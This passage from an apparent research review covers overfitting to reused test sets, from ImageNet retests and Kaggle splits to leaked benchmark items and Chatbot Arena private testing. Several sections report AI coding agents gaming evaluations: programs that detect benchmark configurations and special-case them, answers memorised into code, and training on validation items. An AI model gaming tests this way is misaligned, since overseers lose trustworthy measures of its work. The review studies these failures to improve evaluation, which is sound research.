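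Subsidies can bring some of these developers back. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company tests in stages and can give up at any point, and the regulator refunds part of its costs if the product is approved. In the drug example, a refund of half the trial's cost would be worth 4 million dollars on average to a company with an effective drug, but only 250,000 to one with an ineffective drug. With a prize of 100 million, the ineffective drug would still lose money. In simulations based on antibiotics data, staged testing and the subsidy together increased the benefit to society by more than 35% over standard trials without stages.

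Competition can make entry unprofitable even for a company with strong evidence. *Strategic Multi-Agent Resource Allocation via Statistical Contracts* (Chugg, Jordan and Ramdas, 2026) shows that when companies share a fixed budget, rivals whose evidence grows faster can take nearly all of it. Suppose a funder divides 10 million dollars in proportion to evidence, and one company's evidence reaches 1,000 while its rival's reaches a million. The first company gets about 10,000 dollars, a tenth of a 100,000-dollar entry fee, although its product is very probably good. If the funder counts evidence only up to 1,000, each company gets 5 million dollars.

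## Fresh test sets for ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and Kaggle

Retests of heavily used test sets have found far less overfitting than the worst-case theory allows. For almost ten years, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 pictures and saw exact scores with no added noise. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether that progress held on new pictures.

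### Rebuilding two test sets

CIFAR-10 consists of small images in ten classes. For the new test set, the team drew candidates from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the original was drawn, and matched the original's keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team did the labelling, which paid labellers had done for the original. The final set had 2,000 images. For ImageNet, the team again took pictures from the photo site Flickr, using only those uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowdworkers looked at grids of 48 candidates and picked those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The new set had 10,000 pictures, with selection frequencies matched to those of the old set.

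Every classifier did worse on the new images. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the best ImageNet model's from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error could not explain these drops, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of at most 1 point. Either the models had overfitted to the old images, or the new images were harder.

To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models come from a longer history of tuning on the same test set, so they should have overfitted more. If their gains were partly luck, they should shrink on new images. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with 1.69 extra points on the new one, and each extra point on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.11. The models also stayed in almost the same order.

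Even without overfitting, the slope should be above 1 when the new images are harder, because harder images leave more room for improvement. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, both on the scale of a normal distribution. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, that amount can be estimated from an older CIFAR-10 network, which fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. The model then predicts that the best classifier should fall from 98.4% to 95.5%, exactly as it did. On ImageNet, the same calculation starting from AlexNet, a 2012 network, predicts 73.7% for the best classifier, which got 72.2%. Overfitting could explain this 1.5-point gap, but so could sampling error or a different spread of difficulty.

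Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation had lowered every model's score by about the same number of points. Arora and Zhang (2021) give a reason to doubt this in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*. Scores for methods that predate ImageNet fell by a similar amount, although nobody had tuned those methods on its test set.

### How the crowdworkers' choices moved the scores

The best evidence that the new images were harder came from two more ImageNet test sets, which the team built from the same candidate images using stricter selection rules. All the images in the three sets had correct labels.

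| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the old test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule changed accuracy by about 14 points, as much as the gap between the weakest and strongest networks developed after AlexNet. But the old test set had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so the matched set should have been about as hard as the old one.

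*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the remaining drop to noise in the selection frequencies. If 70% of all workers would select an image, its frequency measured with ten workers has a standard error of 14 points. Choosing images by their measured frequencies therefore favours those whose ten workers selected them more often than workers in general would, and these images are harder than their frequencies indicate. After Engstrom and colleagues measured the frequencies again and corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, with an uncertainty of 1.5 points.

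### Kaggle's private split

Kaggle's contests avoid the problem of matching old and new items, because the organiser splits one test set into a public part, on which contestants see their scores, and a private part. When the split is random, both parts are equally hard on average, so systematically higher scores on the public part than on the private part are a sign of adaptive overfitting.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In all but one of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private accuracy rose together at nearly the same rate.

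One of the largest contests, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items. A worst-case attacker who saw that many exact scores could have come close to a perfect public score. Even if contestants had fixed every submission in advance, the union bound would guarantee the public scores only to within 4.7 points. Yet the top tenth of submissions did about a point better on the private part than on the public one. In another large contest, on insurance purchases, the top submissions did about a point worse on the private part.

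There were some signs of mild overfitting. In the four largest contests, gaps between public and private scores were often larger than a random split would produce, and they departed most from chance among the top tenth of submissions. Teams' first submissions, which had the least opportunity to adapt, came closest to what chance predicts. However, these tests are very sensitive. With 200,000 items, even a tiny gap is statistically significant. A gap that arises by chance in one submission can also recur in similar ones.

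Five of the accuracy contests had much larger gaps:

- In a contest on robots, the organisers confirmed that the split was not properly random.
- A contest on brain recordings had about 4,000 test items, but they came from only seven people.
- One contest had 90 public items.
- Two had private parts of 209 and 100 items.

Roelofs and colleagues do not count these as cases of adaptive overfitting. For the last two, they note that the gap shrank among the best submissions, where overfitting should be worst. A score on 100 items also has a standard error of up to 5 points. But they acknowledge that very small test sets make it easier to work out which items are public and overfit to them. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items. The reassuring result therefore comes mostly from large test sets, and the contests they set aside are the ones most like a pool of expert grades.

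### Four explanations

One reason researchers have proposed for why ordinary developers do so much less harm than an attacker is that their models are alike. Mania and colleagues found that two ImageNet models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if they had made mistakes independently. One model can beat another by luck only on images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. With 1,000 items and two equally good models, the standard error of the difference in scores falls from 1.9 points at 62% agreement to 1.2 points at 85%.

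For models fixed in advance, this similarity lets ImageNet support about four times as many models with the same guarantee. The number rises to about 100 million if some images are easy for every model and mistakes on the rest are independent. Arora and Zhang object that this assumption is hard to verify. For adaptive development, the guarantee requires similarity among all the models a developer might have built, including those nobody built. Mania and colleagues did find even greater agreement, about 97.5%, among CIFAR-10 models from an automated search that adapted based on its own scores.

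Having many possible labels also helps. A random guess among 1,000 labels is right so rarely that the scores of random lists hardly vary. On ImageNet's 50,000 images their standard error is 0.014 points, compared with 0.22 points if there were only two labels. An attacker therefore has much less luck to collect. Feldman and colleagues proved that with *m* labels and up to about *n*/*m* queries, the inflation is at most of order

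$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{nm}}$$

ignoring logarithms. Their own efficient attack was weaker than this limit, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) settled how much overfitting is possible. Many labels cannot explain the whole result, because 40 of the 120 Kaggle contests used a score designed for problems with two classes.

Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, looked instead at how developers use feedback. In their model, a developer carries a summary of past scores and uses it to choose the next query. For a "progressive" developer, the influence of each old score shrinks by a factor λ, below 1, in every round. With λ = 0.5, a score has lost 99.9% of its influence after ten rounds. Since people and computers work with limited precision, the influence eventually disappears altogether. Each query then depends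 on only a fixed number of recent scores, and the tree of possible systems stops growing so fast. The organiser can keep the error for *t* queries to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln t}{n}},\qquad K\approx\frac{\ln\bigl(1/(1-\lambda)\bigr)}{\ln(1/\lambda)}$$

again ignoring smaller factors. *K* is 1 for λ = 0.5, 22 for λ = 0.9 and 458 for λ = 0.99, so the benefit depends heavily on how quickly developers forget. A "conservative" developer does the opposite and pays less and less attention to new scores. In that case too, the error grows only with a power of the logarithm of *t*, provided that the organiser adds noise.

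Arora and Zhang call the idea of short memory interesting but ultimately untestable. There is also some evidence against it. Later ImageNet models inherited AlexNet's procedures for preparing images and training models, and software can preserve a lucky choice after researchers have forgotten the score that led to it.

Their own explanation is that successful methods have short descriptions. They imagine a referee who knew everything about the field until the test set was created and then fell asleep. If this referee can rebuild a model from *b* bits of instructions, the model is one of at most 2^*b* that the referee could have listed before seeing any test data. The union bound applies to that list, however many scores the developers looked at. The instructions must describe anything invented after the test set was created, because researchers may have adopted it for its scores on that test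 set.

Arora and Zhang wrote such instructions for ResNet-152, a well-known ImageNet model. They needed 426 to 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether the referee already knew AlexNet. The correct label was missing from the model's five guesses on 4.49% of the test images. According to the bound, the true rate is at most 7.4% to 9.5%. That rules out severe overfitting but not a loss of two or three points. A later section describes an experimental test of the idea with AI research agents.

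These explanations are compatible, and Mania and colleagues expect several of them to operate together. Recht and colleagues found little in their data to favour one over another.

### Tuning on small data

More recent experiments have measured the effect of selection directly by tuning *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer fixes before training a model. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models on five tasks. For each run, they tried 30 random settings and compared picking the best by its score on a separate validation set with picking the best by its score on the test set.

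Picking settings on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller set of sentence pairs that may or may not be paraphrases. The gain was zero in 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, nearly always because both methods had picked the same setting, but in only 13% of the MRPC runs. When the team scored the chosen CIFAR-10 models on Recht and colleagues' 2,000 new images, those picked on the test set had no clear advantage, as one would expect if the gain came from adaptive overfitting.

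The rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. On MRPC, two adjacent models swapped places. If only the developer of the second-best MRPC model had tuned on the test set, that model would have scored 87.1% and overtaken the best one, at 86.2%. The search was also mild. It picked settings at random, without reacting to earlier scores, and one search of 30 settings is far less than years of tuning by a whole field.

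Selection can also make developers replace a better system with a worse one. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this overtuning. They reanalysed seven collections of tuning runs to check whether the setting that won on validation data did worse on test data than an earlier winner. Among runs in which tuning had achieved a noticeable improvement at some point, about 60% had no overtuning, and in about 10% the final choice was worse than the setting the run had started with.

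Overtuning was more common with little data. One of the collections used datasets of 500, 1,000 and 5,000 items, so a single 20% holdout could contain as few as 100. More than half of its runs had some overtuning, and over 15% lost their entire gain. The odds of overtuning were about 47% lower with 5,000 items than with 500. Averaging scores over 25 different splits of the data, instead of using a single holdout, cut the odds by about 38%.

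Schneider and colleagues also compared random search with two methods that use earlier scores to choose the next setting. The adaptive methods overtuned slightly more often, but by about a quarter less when they did. One of them also found settings that did better on the test data. Using earlier scores can therefore help a developer find real improvements as well as ones due to chance.

### Leaked test items

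The retests covered image classifiers and contest entries, most of which learned from a fixed training set, but language models learn from vast collections of text that may include the test itself. The evidence that repeated scoring did little harm doesn't show how much harm this contamination does.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test items in four publicly available base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced another complete test question along with its reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base did so for 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of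 the OpenBookQA questions.

They then marked every leaked item as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which took it from first place to last, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh, because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. It may also miss leaks, because a model can learn from an item without being able to recite it.

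Kimi K3.1 Pro, a finished model, showed subtler signs. One task asked for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without giving any vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi to list its instructions, it gave exactly the four ranges that the hidden grading program checked. An automated judge found such unexplained knowledge in Kimi's ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one for its predecessor.

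A private split offers no protection if both the public and private parts have leaked, and it does not reveal flaws that affect both parts equally. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Kaggle contest on radio signals in which the organisers had processed the files in order of their labels, so contestants could work out the labels from the timestamps, as easily for private items as for public ones.

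Sculley and colleagues were surprised that overfitting had done so little harm, and they now consider leakage the greater danger. They would treat a test as leaked once anyone has posted it online or sent it to a model over the internet. They propose a steady supply of contests with new tasks. All of them worked at Kaggle, which sells such contests, but the leaks they describe are still a good reason to use new test items.

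### What carries over to human checks

The hospital group's pool of 1,000 diagnoses is a tenth of the minimum that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. Short descriptions give almost no protection against overfitting at this size. For a system that scores 50%, a description of 426 bits would guarantee the score only to within 39 points. A guarantee to within 5 points would require a description of no more than about three bits, enough to pick one of eight systems. Similarity between models still helps, but yes/no verdicts lack the protection that many labels provide. The retests also mostly cover contests with a single score, and Allouah and Duchi's results suggest that leaderboards with many criteria are more vulnerable.

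A pool of verdicts from only a few graders can hold less information than its size suggests, as did the brain recordings from seven people. With seven specialists instead of the 20 in the earlier example, the standard error for 1,000 verdicts would be 4.5 points instead of 2.9.

Errors in the verdicts make luck matter more. Suppose one in ten recorded yes/no diagnoses is wrong at random. A change that makes a system right on another 2% of patients then raises its expected score by only 1.6 percentage points, while the chance variation in the score stays the same. Developers will therefore more often discard useful changes and keep ones that scored well by luck.

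The effect of higher stakes on overfitting is harder to assess. On Kaggle, the large gaps between public and private scores occurred almost entirely in contests that teachers ran for their classes, not in those with prize money. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the class contests had weaker quality control. But the prizes depended on private scores, so contestants had nothing to gain from an inflated public score, while a company that advertises its public score does benefit from inflating it. ImageNet researchers also built their reputations on scores from a shared test set, and most of their progress was real, although probably few of them were trying to game the test.

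Small pools also make overfitting hard to detect. The hospital group would need about 39,000 old diagnoses and as many new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point drop in one system's score. If it hired other specialists for the new ones, their different habits could move the score by more than 1 point, as the choice of images did for ImageNet.

The group can avoid this second problem by collecting all its diagnoses at once and keeping a random part private from the start. Recht and colleagues knew of no such reserve for ImageNet or CIFAR-10. With 500 public and 500 private diagnoses, the difference between a system's two scores would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points, so the group could detect only a large inflation. Once the group publishes private scores and developers start to build on them, the reserve is no longer independent, and the next check needs new diagnoses.

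## AI research agents that reuse a validation set

Arora and Zhang attribute mild overfitting to successful methods having short descriptions. This explanation is hard to test on people because researchers can't be made to forget the scores they have seen, but an AI agent can be restarted with an empty memory. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses such restarts to test the explanation on agents that do machine-learning research.

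Each agent was a Claude Opus model that could write and run code. It edited a training script, trained a model and got the model's score on a *validation set*, a pool of data used to choose between versions during development. It kept the change if the score improved, then tried another, for up to several hundred rounds. Most of these training runs were limited to five to ten minutes, so an agent can make 200 submissions in a day or two, while the Baidu team took over five months to make 200 to ImageNet.

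The eight tasks included predicting incomes from census data, classifying images and training a small language model. Another was training a *reward model*, which learns from people's choices between two answers to predict which answer they would prefer. Its validation set held 5,000 human comparisons. The researchers also scored every new best model on fresh items that the agents never had access to. These scores stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks, so agents that saw only scores did not visibly overfit, even though they used up queries much faster than people do.

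### Passing on a result in 32 tokens

The first test checks whether a result can be reproduced from a very short description. Each time the first agent reaches a new best score, a second agent reads its logs and condenses the winning method into a prompt of at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), then into another of at most 32. A third agent gets the prompt, the training data and some starter code, but no access to the validation set or to the first agent's code and logs. It builds a model from the description, and the researchers score that model on the validation set. If the original score depended on many peculiarities of the validation set, the new model should score lower, because the prompt is too short to describe them all.

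With both 32 and 64 tokens, the copies came within 5% of the original score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The failures were two ImageNet checkpoints and one CIFAR-10 checkpoint. All four reward-model checkpoints passed. In a longer series on the language model, performance held up at 16 tokens and fell sharply at 8, when the prompt no longer had room for the batch size and other settings.

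With an empty prompt, a fresh agent did only about as well as the first agent's first attempt, so the descriptions mattered. But on two tasks, a 5% margin is too wide to show this. On sentence sentiment classification, agents with an empty prompt reached 91.1% and the best models about 94.3%, which is only 3.5% higher in relative terms. The census task had a similar gap. A fresh agent with no description would probably have passed on both, so the eight checkpoints from these tasks are weak evidence.

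A short prompt can also encode a choice that scored well by luck. Identifying the luckiest of 20 variants takes less than five bits, which fits in a single token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the union bound over all possible 32-token prompts guarantees only that the copy's score on 5,000 items is within about 20 points of its true accuracy. Bertran and colleagues call this bound loose, since real prompts use a tiny part of that vocabulary, and note that it applies to the copy, not the original model. The test is good evidence against wholesale memorisation of the validation set, but it could miss an inflation of two or three points.

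### One bit per query

In the second test, the agent learns only whether its latest model beat its previous best. The original Ladder requires a minimum margin of improvement and publishes the new score, but this version does neither. On all eight tasks, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on the fresh items as agents that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that agents mostly choose between quite different methods, whose effects are large enough to detect without exact scores.

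One-bit feedback also allows a guarantee for the agent's own models, provided the organiser fixes two limits in advance. Here the agent could make at most 50 queries and had to stop after seven improvements, counting its first model as one.

As with the original Ladder, the proof counts the possible histories. With the training data and all random choices fixed, each series of answers leads to one particular model. The first improvement always comes at query 1, and the other *j* − 1 can fall anywhere among the remaining 49 queries. The number of models that could ever be the *j*-th improvement is therefore at most

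$$N_j=\binom{49}{j-1}$$

This is 1 for the first improvement, 1,176 for the third and about 14 million for the seventh. With a 5% risk divided equally among the seven improvements, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a margin of

$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\cdot 7\,N_j/0.05)}{2n}}$$

| Improvement | 5,000 items | 1,000 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.4 points | 5.3 points | 7.5 points |
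| Third | 3.6 points | 8.0 points | 11.3 points |
| Fifth | 4.2 points | 9.5 points | 13.4 points |
| Seventh | 4.7 points | 10.5 points | 14.9 points |

With 5,000 items, a rise of 7.1 points from an agent's first model to its seventh shows progress at 95% confidence. If the hospital group let agents use only 500 of its diagnoses and kept the rest in reserve, the same confidence would require a rise of over 22 points. One-bit feedback still helps a lot at that size, because publishing exact scores for 50 adaptive queries would widen the guaranteed margin to about 56 points.

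A sharper inequality narrows the margin for systems that are nearly always right. For a CIFAR-10 model that scored 94%, the margin shrank from 4.7 points in both directions to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The inequality hardly helps when people choose between two similarly good chatbots: at a win rate of 50% on 500 votes, the last margin falls only from 14.9 to 14.5 points. Bertran and colleagues calculated these intervals for their five classification tasks, where the actual gap between validation and fresh scores was at most 1.9 points. They have no intervals for the reward model, because its error measure lacks the upper limit that the proof requires.

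### Agents that train on the test items

Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They gave the agents the validation items with their labels and told them that their "SOLE OBJECTIVE is to maximize validation accuracy". On five tasks, they also shrank the validation set. For CIFAR-10, they cut it to 200 images and made 10% of the labels noisy.

At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was now more than 10% better than the score on fresh items. The reproduction test, this time with 128-token prompts, flagged all 38. It also flagged 6 of the other 64, so 38 of its 44 flags were correct.

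The agents got these gains by training on the validation items, which is contamination rather than adaptive overfitting. The result shows that reproduction can expose this kind of training, but it is much weaker evidence that reproduction can detect the slow accumulation of lucky choices. A system that is right 90% of the time but scores 92% is only 2.2% above its true accuracy. That is well within the test's 5% tolerance, yet a two-point lead can decide a leaderboard.

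### Programs that recognise their benchmark

In Gallego's experiments on graphics chips, many of the models' winning programs contained what he calls *fingerprints*, code that checks which configuration is running and behaves differently if that configuration is in the test. The models did this without being told to game the test.

In one cryptographic task involving polynomials, every tested configuration had degree 2. Claude Opus 4.7 added faster code for degree 2, which made the program about eight times as fast in the test. On the held-out configuration, which had degree 3, the program ran 10% slower than the one the search had started from. The task description prohibited hard-coding configuration values. The added code met this rule because it read the degree at run time and then checked whether it was 2.

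Three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote special code for that too, so their programs passed the held-out test. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the revealing lines. Without them, the models wrote none of the special code that the disclosure had prompted. One GPT-5.5 program fell from 2.3 to 0.68 times the starting speed on the held-out configuration. The number of programs that passed hardly changed, from seven of nine with the lines to eight of nine without them.

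Gallego also proved that one-bit feedback can't rule out inflation if a program can tell test items apart. Suppose a company sorts patients into 100 equally common groups by age and symptoms, and pairs the groups up. For each pair, it submits a system that is 10 points more accurate than a fixed reference system on one group and 10 points less accurate on the other. The organiser says only which system scored higher, and this reveals which group has more patients in the pool. After 50 comparisons, the company builds a system that favours the more common group in every pair. Its true accuracy equals the reference system's, but its score is higher. With *m* groups, *n* items and a shift of σ points, the inflation in his simulations averaged about

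$$0.56\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}$$

For 500 diagnoses, that is 2.5 points. The attack needs comparisons with a fixed reference, and Gallego did not work it out for a rule that always compares with the latest best system. He found that the attack is weaker when the held-out configurations come from a very large range of values, each of them unlikely, because a program that names particular values then has little chance of naming the right ones. Code that exploits broader patterns in the data can still overfit.

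### Access, feedback and instructions

Two smaller studies help separate the possible causes. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) had agents write a program to identify Quran verses in 258 transcripts of recitations. At first, the scoring report gave the correct verses whenever the program failed. In each of three runs, OpenAI's Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers directly into the program, many of them answers to particular transcripts. Claude Code did not write any into the program in its three runs.

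The team then set aside 107 transcripts, told the agents about them, removed the correct answers from the report and isolated each run from the others. After these changes, no program contained memorised verse numbers. Codex still tuned heavily on the remaining transcripts, but this did no apparent harm. On the hidden transcripts that contained recitation, its average error was 0.085, compared with 0.121 for Claude Code.

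In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them. It had the results of six models and received the average error when each was predicted from the other five. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. The error for a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

| Study | Access | Feedback | Instructions | Result |
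|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues, main tests | Items hidden | One score or one bit | Try a range of approaches | No visible overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | Items and labels | Anything computable from them | Maximise the score | Overfitting at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Gallego | Configuration readable by the program | Speed and correctness for each configuration | Write general code | 16 of 53 gains didn't carry over |
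| Askarbekuly and colleagues, first study | Items visible | Score and correct answers | Improve the score, keep it simple | Memorised answers in three of six runs |
| *cua-speedrun* | Results of all six models | One average error | Reduce the error | No gain on a seventh model |

The failures clearly did not require aggressive instructions. In every case that went wrong, the agent or its program could tell the test items apart, usually with the help of detailed feedback. Two of the pools were also tiny, with three configurations per task in Gallego's study and six models in *cua-speedrun*. Of these comparisons, only Gallego's rerun with the revealing lines removed isolates one cause. The stress test changed access and instructions together on every task, and Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four things at once.

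Hiding the items is therefore the first precaution for an organiser with a few hundred expert grades, but the evidence that it is enough comes from pools at least ten times as large.

### Longer searches and fresh checks

Earlier agents had done worse on test data the longer they searched, which looked like overfitting to the reused validation set. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) traced most of this decline to unreliable scoring. On 30 Kaggle contests, agents that scored their own models on changing splits of the data reached an average leaderboard percentile of 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When the researchers fixed the split, hid the labels and did the scoring themselves, the percentile rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. Choosing the final model with the heavily used data did almost as well as choosing it with untouched data. The earlier agents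 had apparently been misled by lucky splits and bugs in their own scoring code. The researchers warn that true overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

*Arbor*, the agent system in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), adopts a new version only if it improves the score on held-out data. This filters out changes that help only on the development data, but each decision is another query to the held-out set.

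Testing a system on new items of the same kind cannot show whether it was tuned too narrowly to that kind. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents used data on flights from 2006 to improve prediction programs, and the gains also appeared on other flights from that year. Only about a third of the gain remained on a million flights from 2007, and the researchers did not test why.

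Fresh tests during development can improve the product itself. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had agents write programs that play computer games, then tested the programs on unseen game instances. In one game, agents chose to end 91 sessions, and in 65 of these their last test contained no new instance. Huang and Xiao then paused some sessions and continued each in two copies, one with the old test instances and one with fresh ones. For Claude Fable 5, the copy with fresh instances produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points; three other pairs were never completed. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 showed no clear benefit. Most of Opus 5's programs were already close to a perfect score, and some Sonnet 5 sessions never used the test instances.

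## Private model testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. Visitors ask their own questions, so developers face no fixed set of test items, and new human judgments come in every day. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite the ranking when they launch models. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names and keep the results private. This lets them release the highest-scoring variant and learn what the site's voters like. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and concluded that it distorts the ranking. The site's operators disputed many of their figures.

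### From votes to a score

Researchers from several universities launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Each comparison is called a *battle*. By April 2025, the site had collected about 3 million votes.

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The operators therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks chess players and sports teams. It gives each model a score *S* and assumes that model A beats model B with probability

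$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(S_B-S_A)/400}}$$

The operators choose the scores that best fit all the votes. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of battles, 100 points about 64%, and 400 points about 91%. Two models' scores can be compared even if the models have never been in the same battle. If model A beats model B 64% of the time and B beats model C 64% of the time, A's score will be about 200 points above C's, which predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

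Singh and colleagues calculate that if a model faces equally strong opponents, the standard error of its score after *n* votes is about 347/√*n*. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

### What the audit found

The audit covered about 2 million battles and 243 public models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of its authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. They began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

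The site's published data left out private tests. To find them, the team ran a script from January to March 2025 that entered about 150 battles a day and asked the models who they were. The site discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should have had little effect on the scores. Across 5,864 battles, the team attributed 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Reka, a small startup, had one private model, and no academic laboratory had any. These attributions rely on the models' own answers, so some may be wrong. The team could not identify the developers of another 14 models.

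The company that runs the site, then named LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine variants in 2025, more than it had for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues maintained that only some developers had known they could test several variants at once. Their counts show that developers used private testing very unequally, but this alone doesn't show that the operators refused anyone.

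Access to data from battles was also unequal. The team estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena objected that an earlier figure of 8.8% for open models had left out open-weight ones such as Meta's Llama, and put the correct share at 40.9%. The audit's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, only 2.3 percentage points below LMArena's figure.

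Private variants increase a developer's share of the prompts because each one takes part in its own battles. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Companies that run their own models see every prompt the site sends them. Those whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

The audit also compared how often the site showed each company's models. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each appeared in 34% of the sampled battles, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. This comparison exaggerates the gap because each daily figure comes from only 100 to 200 battles, and because taking the highest figure favours companies with many models, as picking the best of many scores does. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

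### How many points luck can add

A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the best score benefits from chance. Singh and colleagues tried to estimate the gain by drawing each simulated variant's score from a normal distribution centred on 1,200 and recording the highest. The May 2025 revision of their paper gives two incompatible results. The main text says ten variants add about 100 points, but an appendix puts the gain from 20 variants at 50. The first result would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

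LMArena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* points out that the assumed spread determines the result of this simulation, which doesn't model votes. The company ran its own simulation, based on real votes and identical variants, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

A normal approximation gives a similar answer. The highest of 50 independent draws is on average 2.25 standard errors above the mean, and with 3,000 votes the standard error is 6.34 points:

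$$2.25\times 6.34\approx 14\text{ points}$$

Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for the same case because its formula is accurate only for very large numbers of variants. Ties may explain part of the difference between 14 and 11. If a tie counts as half a win for each model, scores vary less, and the estimate falls to 12 points when 30% of comparisons are ties.

Real variants are rarely identical. The same appendix gives an example of 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest measured score will then be about 47 points above the average variant's. About 43 of those points are a real difference in what voters prefer, and about 4 are luck. The inflation is smaller than with identical variants because chance has less influence on which variant scores highest.

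Singh and colleagues call the whole gain a bias. LMArena replies that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. LMArena is right about the 43 points as far as the accuracy of the published score is concerned. But the audit also raises a question of fairness. In another of its simulations, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose from several variants while the rival submitted only one. In such cases, the ranking partly reflects how many variants each developer could test.

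Even a lucky gain of 11 to 14 points can change a model's rank near the top of the leaderboard. A lead of that size means winning about 52% of battles against an otherwise equal model, which few users would notice. But Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that the top 50 models on Arena were only 50 points apart in May 2026. If their scores were evenly spaced, each point would be worth about one place. In 2025, the site reduced this effect by taking confidence intervals into account when it assigned ranks.

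### How fresh votes dilute the luck

The luck that led the developer to choose a model does not affect new votes on it after release. If the operators combine old and new votes, the inflation shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total. Inflation of 14 points after 3,000 private votes falls to 7 after 3,000 new votes and to 1.4 after 27,000 new votes. If the operators count only new votes, the inflation disappears immediately, but the score is noisy again until enough new votes arrive.

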